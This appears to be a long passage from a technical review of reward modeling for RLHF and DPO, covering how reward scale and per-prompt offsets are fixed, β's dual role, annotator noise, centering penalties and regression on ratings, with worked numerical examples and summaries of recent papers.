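Developers often subtract the mean from reward scores and divide by the standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the optimal policy. Dividing by s replaces r/β with r/(sβ), so it has the same effect as multiplying β by s.

This makes β easier to carry over between reward models, but the result depends on which scores are used to compute s. In the earlier pair of reward models, the first gives scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the second adds an offset of 4 on prompt 2. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1.08 for the first model and 1.29 for the second. If the offset were 100, it would be 49. Dividing by 49 would shrink the gap on prompt 1 from 1 to 0.02, and with β = 1 the policy would hardly move from the reference model. The prompt offset doesn't change the optimum by itself, but it does when it changes s. A developer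 can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's own mean before computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.64 whatever the offset.

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which avoids the offset but gives every prompt its own effective β, proportional to the spread of its scores. With two responses per group, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 5, so a near-tie pushes the policy as strongly as a clear preference.

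### Two jobs for β in DPO

DPO has no separate stage for setting the KL coefficient, so its single β accounts for both the KL penalty and annotator noise. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes β as the KL coefficient divided by the annotators' noise scale (the λ/T above), two quantities that the preference data can't separate.

Kruzhilov also shows that β changes the speed of training. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βΔ), and its gradient with respect to Δ is −β σ(−βΔ), which starts at −β/2. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the first updates ten times smaller under plain gradient descent, even though the optimum is ten times further away. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3 and found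 that the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. At the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token with β = 0.002 and 0.54 with β = 0.01. With β below 0.002, the policy hardly moved.

A simple model reproduces this shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when the size of its gradient falls below a tolerance ε. Solving β σ(−βΔ) = ε gives

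Δ = (1/β) log(β/ε − 1)

If β is 2ε or less, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and Δ stays at 0. Δ is largest at about β = 4.6ε and falls beyond that. Kruzhilov estimated ε at about 0.0006, so β had no effect below 0.0012 and its greatest effect near 0.0028. Since ε was fitted to these runs and combines gradient noise, learning-rate decay and training length, the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict the best β for another model. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each update, hide much of the effect until β is very small.

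The loss is a poor guide when comparing runs, because it depends only on βΔ. A run with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 has the same loss on a pair, 0.31, as a run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100, but the second run has multiplied the odds of the winner by e^100 instead of e^10. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence differed several-fold.

Dividing the loss by β would make the initial gradient −1/2 for every β. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that removes the direct effect of β on the size of the updates without changing the optimum for any positive β. A developer could achieve much the same by retuning the learning rate, but neither approach separates λ from T.

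### Doubtful prompts and trivial prompts

A single KL coefficient β can compensate for a single unknown annotator noise temperature T, but not for a temperature T(x) that varies from prompt to prompt. Multiplying a prompt's true rewards and its T(x) by the same number leaves the choice probabilities for that prompt unchanged, so preference data can't determine the scale of each prompt's rewards.

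Suppose one prompt asks whether two medicines are safe together. One of the two answers is much better, but annotators find it hard to tell which. Another prompt asks for a birthday greeting, and one answer has a small flaw that annotators easily notice. In both cases, 73% of annotators choose the better answer. The table assumes that the reference model writes each answer half the time and that the developer wants a penalty of 1 point of true reward per unit of KL divergence.

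| Prompt | True gap | T(x) | Share choosing the better answer | Policy's share with β = 1 | Best share for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 5 | 5 | 73% | 73% | 99% |
| Greeting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 73% | 52% |

On the greeting prompt, the policy gains 0.02 points of true reward but incurs a KL penalty of 0.11, so it would have done better to stay at the reference model. On the medicines prompt, it gains 1.04 points after the penalty, out of a possible 1.81. The right coefficient is 0.2 for the medicines prompt and 10 for the greeting prompt, but the annotators' choices don't show which prompt needs which.

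### Careless annotators and divided opinion

When noise also varies between annotators, pooling their choices distorts the fitted reward gaps. Suppose the careful and hurried teams each judge half of the comparisons. When the true gap is 1, 88% of the careful team and 62% of the hurried team choose the better response, so the pooled share is 75% and the fitted gap is 1.1. When the true gap is 3, the shares are 99.8% and 82%, so the pooled share is 91% and the fitted gap is 2.3. The true gap tripled but the fitted gap about doubled, so no single temperature describes the pooled data.

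People may also disagree because they want different things. A 73% split could come from people who agree on what is better but judge it unreliably, or from a population in which 73% firmly prefer one response and 27% firmly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues note that standard reward modeling treats such conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

Raheja and Pochhi report Qin and colleagues' finding that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, suppose everybody in one population ranks A, B and C at random, while in another, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but nobody in the second ranks B first.

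Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice. This discards the information about scale in those votes. A pair with a 73% majority and one with a 99% majority both become unanimous, and the fitted reward gap on each is then infinite unless something else limits it.

### Using the strength of preferences

Some datasets record how strongly annotators preferred the winner. This could fix the scale if the strengths have known sizes in units of true reward. Suppose 73% of people see the first response as better. Under the logistic model, this fits both a gap of 1 with T = 1 and a gap of 10 with T = 10. The share who see it as better by more than 1 point is σ((gap − 1)/T), which is 50% in the first case and 71% in the second, so knowing this share would distinguish the two cases.

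Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact condition under which such margins determine a prompt's scale. Let comparison e have winner y_w, loser y_l and a known margin m_e, and suppose the model's comparison score is

t_e = (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m_e)/T(x)

The scores t_e determine T(x) and all the compared reward gaps if and only if there is no way to assign a number h(y) to each response such that

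m_e = h(y_w) − h(y_l) for every comparison e

If such an h exists, multiplying T(x) by any positive number a and replacing each reward r with ar + (1 − a)h leaves every t_e unchanged, so the scale is undetermined. Conversely, if one solution's scale is a times another's, with a ≠ 1, then subtracting a times the second solution's rewards from the first's and dividing by 1 − a gives an h that satisfies the equation.

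A prompt with one pair never determines T(x), because h can be m_e for the winner and 0 for the loser. A prompt with three responses can. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with scores t of 0.5, 0 and 1, and every margin is 1. No h fits, because the first two margins add up to 2 but the margin between A and C is 1. Adding the equations for A–B and B–C and subtracting the one for A–C cancels the rewards and leaves 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −(1 + 1 − 1)/T(x). So T(x) is 2, and the true reward gaps are 2, 1 and 3. If the margin between A and C were 2 and the scores were 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the margins would cancel too, and T(x) would be undetermined. For example, a scale of 2 with gaps of 2, 1 and 3 would fit, and so would a scale of 4 with gaps of 3, 1 and 4.

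Real datasets almost never meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues counted 6,766 comparisons over 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2, and no prompt met it. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts did, 11 of them because the same pair appeared with two different strengths. These counts exclude one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself. Even for those 12 prompts, the theorem requires known comparison scores t_e, but a dataset contains only choices and strength labels.

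They therefore fit one network that predicts a scale from features of the prompt, using five auxiliary DPO policies. Each policy scores only prompts left out of its training. They constrain the scale to lie between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. Their best method combines this scale with strength margins and divides each response's implicit reward by its length. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by a separate reward model. The same method with a constant scale beat DPO on 56.6%, so the learned scale seems to help, although all the main results come from one random seed.

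The network fits whatever separates the auxiliary policies' reward gaps from the margins, including errors in those policies, so the gain doesn't show that the network identified the annotators' noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger scale even when nothing else differs, so they normalize by length.

It is also uncertain what a strength label measures. In a check on HelpSteer3, limited to cases where the other annotators agreed on the winner, a held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak and 100% when they were moderate or strong. Stronger preferences were more reproducible, but this would be true whether "strong" means a large gap in reward or a gap that is large compared with the annotator's doubt. If it means the latter, the margin grows with T(x) and can't be used to determine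 T(x). *ResponseRank*, which also learns from preference strength, warns that its scores generally differ from those Bradley-Terry would find from the choices alone.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead uses labels on single responses, which show how likely it is that a response's reward exceeds a known level. Two such levels give two equations for the reward's average and standard deviation, and the method recovered both in a simulation.

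### Scales set by convention

Other methods fix the scale by a rule that can't be tested against the preference data. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a user cares about each of 16 to 29 known reward functions, in order to merge models trained on those rewards. It models the probability that the user prefers one response to another as σ(w·d/T), where w holds the weights, d holds the differences between the two responses' rewards, and T is a temperature. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with T = 0.5 predict the same choices as weights of 1.4 and 0.6 with T = 1. The method requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes 1.4 and 0.6.

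This works because Shen and colleagues standardize each reward function, which fixes its units. They also divide each d by its largest entry, so a pair with slight differences counts as much as a pair with large ones. After that division, no predicted preference could exceed 73% without T. In simulations that followed the model's own assumptions, intervals meant to contain w/T 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals based on the prior alone did about as well and were about as wide, so those few comparisons had added little information. Even without the constraint, w/T is the quantity that choices can determine.

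Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give every pair its own scale s and minimize

−s log σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/s) + ρs

with s between two chosen limits. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the best reward gap is s log(p/(1 − p)). The best s is the lower limit if the entropy of the split, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), exceeds −ρ, and the upper limit if it is below −ρ. For example, take limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5. A 73% pair then gets a gap of 0.1 and an 88% pair a gap of 10, while Bradley-Terry would give 1 and 2.

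In this method, s is large when people agree, which Hong and colleagues note is the opposite of a noise temperature. The method assumes that when people disagree about a pair, the true reward gap is small. This assumption suits the birthday greeting but makes the policy even more timid on the medicines question.

Hong and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, with labels generated from a known reward. The best policies earned more reward than those from the ordinary loss, for example 1,692 against 1,325 on the Hopper task, while the reward models were about equally accurate (91.4% against 92.1%). In a dialogue task, a DPO variant with a slightly different penalty on s raised the win rate over the starting model from 53.4% to 56.0%, with accuracy at 53.6% against 54.4%. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so it is a poor guide to whether the scale suits the policy.

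### Reproducing the human split

One could also choose the regularization so that the policy writes responses in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the policy should write A in 73% of the cases where it writes one of the two. This doesn't require knowing T, because the 73% can be observed directly.

Adjusting β can't always achieve this. If the reference model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, β must be 0.42. If it writes A 80% of the time, no β works, because even an infinite penalty leaves A at 80% and any weaker penalty raises it further. A β of 1 is right only when the reference model favors neither response.

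Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this bias persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In extreme cases the policy ignores minority preferences almost entirely, which they call preference collapse. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the optimum itself is biased. They replace the KL penalty with the policy's own negative log-probability and maximize

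E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]

The reference model drops out of the best policy, which is proportional to exp(r(x, y)). The policy's odds of writing A rather than B therefore equal the odds that people prefer A to B.

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues matched preferences only among responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Since the target comes from the reward model, these figures don't measure whether the policy matches people's actual preferences.

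The method also requires the scores to stay in noise units. If a developer divided them by a standard deviation of 2, a response that 73% of annotators preferred would make up 62% of the policy's responses. If the reward model were overconfident and gave that pair a gap of 3, the share would be 95%. Copying the 27% minority makes sense when those annotators want something different, but if they misjudged the medicines question, the policy would learn to give the worse answer 27% of the time.

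## What levels trained reward models give to different prompts

Preference data do not determine each prompt's level, but a trained reward model still gives every response a score. One can partly predict the resulting levels from the prompt's text.

### How learning the gaps moves the levels

For a reward model with a linear scoring layer, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the score as

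r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

where h(x, y) is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the text, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The constant cancels from every gap, so the Bradley-Terry loss never moves it from its starting value. Each training step changes w by a positive multiple of h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l). If the language model underneath stays fixed and training starts from weights w_0, the average score of the responses to prompt x ends up as

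b + w_0·m(x) + Σ_i a_i (h(x_i, y_w,i) − h(x_i, y_l,i))·m(x)

Here m(x) is the average of h over those responses, the sum runs over the training pairs, and every a_i is positive. A prompt therefore gets a high level if its responses resemble the winners on other prompts more than they resemble the losers. In practice, training also changes the language model, so the formula covers only the simplest case.

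Suppose one number in h measures how detailed a response is, and winners tend to be more detailed than losers by 0.5. A weight of 2 on that number produces a gap of 1. Two answers to a recipe request with detail 1.5 and 1 then score 3 and 2, while two answers to a yes-or-no question with detail 0.5 and 0 score 1 and 0. The gaps are right on both prompts, but the recipe request's level is 2 points higher, even though nobody compared a recipe with a yes-or-no answer.

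Xie and colleagues also show that, for a given prediction error, the change in w is proportional to the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, the two responses were closest together in the reasoning pairs, which produced the smallest gradients. Pairs of very different responses, such as a refusal and a compliant answer, would therefore influence the reward levels most.

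### Pretraining and refusals

The formula doesn't explain why levels should be orderly across thousands of unrelated prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two possible reasons, both of which they call speculation. First, developers fine-tune reward models from pretrained language models on many prompts with few responses each. This may favor a single scale for all prompts, because a shared scale helps the network generalize.

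Indirect evidence suggests that the pretrained model affects reward scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favor, and that the base models' probabilities show the same differences. The pattern persisted when the team trained its own reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model. Both results concern which responses score highly. They make it plausible that a reward model also inherits the general level of the scores it gives to each prompt, but neither measures this.

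The second conjecture is that some responses, such as refusals, lose wherever they appear and so act as a common reference point across prompts. Suppose 95% of people prefer an ordinary answer to a refusal on each of two prompts, which implies a score gap of about 3. If the network scores refusals at −3 on both prompts, ordinary answers score 0 on both. But scores of 2 for the refusal and 5 for the answer on the second prompt would fit the choices equally well, so the common level comes from the network's tendency to score similar texts alike. The explanation also requires refusals to lose consistently, and people may prefer a refusal when the request is harmful. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, for example by removing refusals from the training data and measuring the levels again.

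### Predicting the average score from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested how orderly the levels are. They took 1,000 prompts from each of four categories (coding, math, instruction following and general chat) in the public dataset open-perfectblend. Five language models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion, and Gemma 1 with 7 billion) each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. Three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored all 640,000 responses. The researchers used the mean score of a language model's 32 responses to a prompt to estimate its expected reward on that prompt.

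An off-the-shelf embedding model converted each prompt, without any response, into 1,024 numbers. A ridge regression, which is a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients, then predicted the mean score from those numbers. The regression was fitted on half of the prompts and tested on the other half. R² is the share of the variance in mean scores that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse than that. The table gives the range of R² over the five language models.

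| Prompts | OpenAssistant-RM | GRM-2B-RM | InternLM-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Coding | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Math | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Instruction following | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| General chat | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Hasanaliyev and colleagues call the precision remarkable. It is, since theory allows the levels to be arbitrary, but the size of the effect varies widely. For InternLM-RM, the predictor was nearly useless within math and instruction following, and much of the variance it explained across all prompts may come from differences between categories. The predictor explained more than half of the variance within a category only for GRM-2B-RM's coding scores.

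R² depends on the offset. Suppose the mean scores have a variance of 1 and the predictor leaves half of it unexplained, so R² is 0.5. Then suppose each prompt's scores are shifted by an offset that has a variance of 9 and is unrelated to the original mean scores. If the offset is a linear function of the embedding, a well-fitted predictor absorbs it, the total variance is 10, and R² rises to 0.95. If the offset is a random number for each prompt, 9.5 of the total variance is unexplained and R² falls to 0.05. All three reward models would predict the same human choices, so the figures in the table describe these particular networks and not the preferences they learned.

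### Routing between language models

Predictions with a high R² may still fail to distinguish the language models, because most of the predictable variance could be an offset that all five share. This offset cancels when a router compares the five predictions, so routing works only if the differences between them are accurate. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this by using the difference between two predictions to predict which model's response would score higher. This worked about as well as a classifier trained separately for each pair of models.

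In the main experiment, each model's cost was proportional to its number of parameters, and varying the weight of the cost penalty traced out a curve of regret against cost. The baselines were always using one model, choosing at random, and shuffling the router's own choices among the prompts. Shuffling keeps the cost the same but breaks the connection between prompt and choice, so it shows whether that connection helps. The router did better than all of these baselines under all three reward models. It also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for it, except under GRM-2B-RM, where the rule had slightly lower regret at one higher cost.

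Another router, Zooter, did about as well. It learns to predict the share

exp(r_i)/Σ_j exp(r_j)

where r_i is the score of model i's response and the sum runs over all the models. An offset multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so Zooter's target is free of it while the mean score is not. That the two routers perform alike suggests that the offsets in these reward models were regular enough to do the simpler method little harm.

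The simpler method makes it easy to add a language model to the pool, since this requires only one new predictor. However, the offset is certain to cancel only if all the predictors are fitted in the same way on the same prompts. A predictor fitted later on different prompts would have a different error in its estimate of the offset, which would bias the comparison for or against the new model.

Choosing by mean score also assumes that the mean represents a model's typical response. If the scores of two models each vary around their means with a spread of at most σ (in a technical sense that limits extreme values), Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that the model with the higher mean wins at least

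1 − exp(−gap²/(4σ²))

of the time. The guarantee is 63% for a gap of 2σ but only 22% for a gap of σ, which is worse than a coin toss and so of no use.

The router's choices could also be unaffected by the offset and still be poor, since the same reward model was used to train the router and to measure its regret. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models score some language models higher than human preferences justify. GRM-2B-RM is built on Gemma, and three of the five candidates were Gemma models, so a bias towards its own family could have affected the routing. A further test avoided this problem by using 12,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The router nearly matched the rule that was given the categories. In this test, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, which has a fixed zero and can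 be compared across prompts.

### Levels attached to a format

A reward model reads the prompt and the response as one text, so any offset it learns may depend on the response as well as the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the model often learns an offset tied to the kind of response a prompt usually receives, a tendency they call prompt-template bias.

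Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to anything written as a technical article and nothing to advertisements. If every training response to an article request is an article, and every response to an advertisement request is an advertisement, the 3 points cancel in every training pair. During reinforcement learning, the policy may answer an advertisement request with an article. The article then gets the extra 3 points and scores higher than a proper advertisement unless its content scores at least 3 points lower. The offset now causes an error in ranking responses to the same prompt, which subtracting a baseline cannot remove.

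Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats and trained a reward model on it. The model gave technical articles much higher scores than other formats. For a prompt requesting a healthy-eating slogan, it scored a technical article (−3.01) slightly above an advertisement (−3.15), a gap equivalent to a 53% preference. It also ranked the technical article first for a prompt requesting a reflection on AI research, but last for one requesting a journal entry about the stars, so the bias doesn't determine every ranking.

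Their remedy adds a second output, C(x), which the network computes at the last token of the prompt. Training penalizes the squared distance between C(x) and each of the two scores, and the developer later subtracts C(x) from the reward. In the slogan example, the advertisement then led by 1.57. The subtraction can't have caused this change, because C(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. The reordering must come from the effect of the penalty on training. If a pair has midpoint M and gap d, the penalty equals

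2(M − C(x))² + d²/2

so it also shrinks the gaps, which may be why it costs accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does, and that they have no proof that the method ranks off-format responses correctly.

On RewardBench, the penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 89.7% to 74.0% but raised it on reasoning from 52.2% to 55.4%. After PPO, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored higher on a reading test (31.6 against 29.5) but slightly lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test (2.98 against 3.09). A version that also corrects for response length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench, but that gain can't be attributed to the format correction alone.

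### Scores that hardly depend on the prompt

In the extreme case, a reward model would ignore the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss permits this because each response pair usually appears with only one prompt. They replaced the prompts in two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, with others drawn at random. The model's reward gaps between paired responses stayed centered near their original values.

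This is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. A fluent answer should perhaps beat a garbled one under any prompt, and when both answers are off topic there may be no correct gap between their scores. A model whose score is a function g(y) of the response alone would still give prompts different levels, because each prompt's level would be the average of g over the responses to it. For example, a model that rewards length would give high levels to prompts that call for long answers, and an embedding of the prompt could predict those levels.

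To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split each gap into a prompt-free part, Δ_free, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related remainder. They choose Δ_free so that

average over prompts of σ(gap − Δ_free) = 1/2

Suppose the gap between two responses' scores is 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts. Then Δ_free, the average gap, is 1, and the remainders are 2, 0 and −2. The remainders average zero, so they give someone who doesn't know the prompt no reason to prefer either response. The split uses gaps because the same score can mean different things under different prompts. Averaging each response's score over its own prompts would mix those prompts' offsets into the average.

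The result depends on the weight given to each prompt. For most datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed probability and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If the original prompt gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. They also warn that a real network may not add the prompt-free and prompt-related parts together, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

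They use the split to choose training data instead, updating first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap. In a dataset where the longer response won 80% of the time, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, it raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model from 72% to 82%. The gains suggest that ordinary training relies too heavily on the response alone, but they don't show whether reward levels became more comparable across prompts.

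### Predictable levels and meaningful levels

Reward scores can vary systematically with the prompt for reasons unrelated to response quality. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The team sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept those that the swap left unchanged, so the model scored the same response under both prompts. Scores were systematically higher when the prompt had the white or male attribute. The size of the difference depended on which prompt had produced the response, so the effect isn't a pure offset, but it is regular, and response quality can't justify it.

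Some learned levels carry information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who also measure how much of the variance in released models' scores lies between prompts, found that subtracting estimated prompt levels made the responses selected from HelpSteer less helpful on average. In the recipe example, the higher level would be informative if people were more satisfied with detailed recipes than with short answers to yes-or-no questions, and misleading if both were exactly what the user wanted, but R² would be the same in either case.

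## Ways of fixing the level: centering, baselines and absolute ratings

Developers can fix the prompt offsets by a convention or with extra data about quality. Suppose one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two useless ones, and 73% of annotators prefer the first response in each pair. A convention that uses only these choices must give both prompts the same level, whereas extra data can give the excellent responses higher scores.

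### Centering each pair on zero

Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair:

η (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

where η is a small positive number. If the pair has midpoint M and gap d, its scores are M + d/2 and M − d/2, so the penalty equals 4ηM². The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap and the penalty only on the midpoint. With one pair per prompt and an independent score for every response, training can therefore minimize the two separately. The best midpoint is 0 for any positive η, however small, and the best gap is the one that the Bradley-Terry loss would have found alone. The excellent pair and the useless pair both score 0.5 and −0.5.

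A score of zero then means that a response is midway in quality between the two responses that annotators compared. A middling response scores −0.5 if the other response was one point better and 0.5 if the other was one point worse. If a developer collects new pairs in which a stronger language model writes the other response, the same middling response gets a lower score.

With more than two responses per prompt, the penalty also affects the gaps. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, and each gap is 1. No scores with these gaps put both midpoints at zero. The penalty is lowest when the scores are 1, 0 and −1, where it equals 2η, and training can reduce it further only by shrinking the gaps. A large η would therefore compress the scores. TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, offers the penalty as an option that is off by default.

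Sun and colleagues study a different loss that also centers each pair. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison, and use the classifier's log odds of winning as the score. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(−M − d/2)) + log(1 + e^(M − d/2))

Adding a constant to both scores changes this loss, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss is the same at midpoints M and −M and is convex in M, so the best midpoint is again 0. When 73% of annotators choose the first response, the log odds of winning are 1 for the first response and −1 for the second. The gap is 2, twice the Bradley-Terry gap, so the KL coefficient would have to double to produce the same policy.

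In their simulations, the classifier generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model when labels were noisy, and worse when fewer than 10% of them were wrong. They compared the two using best-of-n with 500 samples, which neither the offset nor the doubled gap affects.

Reinforcement learning baselines and the anchoring built into DPO are also conventions. The table shows the scores each convention gives to a pair of responses when preferences between them split 73% to 27%.

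| Convention | Score of the first response | Score of the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Centering penalty | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Classifier's log odds of winning | 1 | −1 |
| Subtracting the mean of the two scores | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Subtracting the score of a reference response, here the second | 1 | 0 |
| DPO's implicit reward, with β = 1 and a reference model that favors neither | 0.38 | −0.62 |

Every row is the same for the excellent pair and the useless pair. Some developers subtract a single mean from all scores before reinforcement learning, which does even less to fix the level.

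### Penalties on batches and on the range of scores

Some penalties constrain the scores of many prompts together. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. Offsets of 3 and −3 on two prompts in the same batch cancel in this sum, so the penalty does not remove them.

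The effect on prompt levels depends on the batch size. Suppose the penalty is the square of the batch's average score and each batch contains B random pairs. Its expected value is

μ² + V/B

where μ is the average midpoint over the dataset and V is the variance of the midpoints. Penalizing the square of each pair's midpoint would cost μ² + V. With 64 pairs per batch, the batch penalty thus restrains the overall mean as strongly as the pairwise one but the differences between prompts 64 times more weakly.

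Hong and colleagues used the penalty to prevent over-optimization, not to make scores comparable across prompts. In over-optimization, a reward model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on unseen prompts and responses. They trace it to the language model's internal representations, whose lengths become very uneven during Bradley-Terry training. A very long representation can produce an extreme score, which the penalty discourages. With the penalty, accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with difficult preference pairs, rose by more than 5%. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward models gave answers that were 40% shorter and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7%. These gains are evidence of better ranking and don't show that the levels became more meaningful.

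The developers of InternLM2, a family of language models released in 2024, used a penalty that confines each score r to the range from −5 to 5:

−log(r + 5) − log(5 − r)

For a pair with a given gap, this penalty is also lowest when the midpoint is zero. But it is almost flat in the middle of the range. It is 0.04 higher at a score of 1 than at 0, and 1.02 higher at a score of 4. It therefore prevents very large offsets but does little to remove moderate ones.

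### Regression on ratings

The most direct way to bring in data about quality is to have annotators rate each response, and to train the reward model to predict the ratings. Suppose they give the K responses to a prompt ratings s_1 to s_K, with mean s̄, and the model scores them r_1 to r_K, with mean r̄. The squared error splits into two parts:

Σ_k (r_k − s_k)² = Σ_k ((r_k − r̄) − (s_k − s̄))² + K(r̄ − s̄)²

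This follows from splitting each error r_k − s_k into two parts, (r_k − r̄) − (s_k − s̄) and r̄ − s̄, and squaring their sum. Over all responses, the cross terms add up to 2(r̄ − s̄) times the sum of the first part, which is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

Adding an offset c(x) to every r_k leaves the first part unchanged, since each score and the mean rise by the same amount. The second part becomes

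K(r̄ + c(x) − s̄)²

which is zero only when c(x) = s̄ − r̄. The first part therefore teaches the model the gaps within a prompt, and the second fixes the prompt's level. If a prompt has only one rated response, the first part is always zero, so the rating determines the level and says nothing about any gap. This is the mirror image of preference data.

Suppose annotators rate the excellent responses 4 and 3 and the useless ones 1 and 0. A model that fits these ratings exactly keeps the 3-point difference between the prompts, which every convention in the table above removes.

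A low regression error doesn't guarantee good rankings. A model that scores both excellent responses 3.5 and both useless ones 0.5 explains 90% of the variance in these four ratings, but it can't rank the responses within either pair. When ratings vary more between prompts than within them, most of the training signal is about the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined this signal's role in a matched experiment with correct, permuted and omitted prompt means.

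Regression also changes the units. A score gap of 1 means one point on the rating scale, which need not correspond to a 73% preference. The scale has a maximum, so two responses to a prompt can both get the top rating even if everyone prefers the same one. Squared error then trains the model to give them equal scores.

### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Comparisons between training on ratings and training on preferences are usually unfair, because the datasets contain different prompts and responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by releasing the preferences that annotators gave on the same response pairs they had rated for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Three to five annotators judged each pair. They first rated both responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was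 slightly better, better or much better.

The team kept the three most similar preference labels for each pair. It dropped pairs on which even these three disagreed widely and pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. It then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
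|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry on preferences | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by preference strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 | 84.9 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference is. With this weighting, preferences did about as well as ratings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the data format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. But RewardBench measures accuracy within prompts, so the table does not show how well the ratings fixed the levels.

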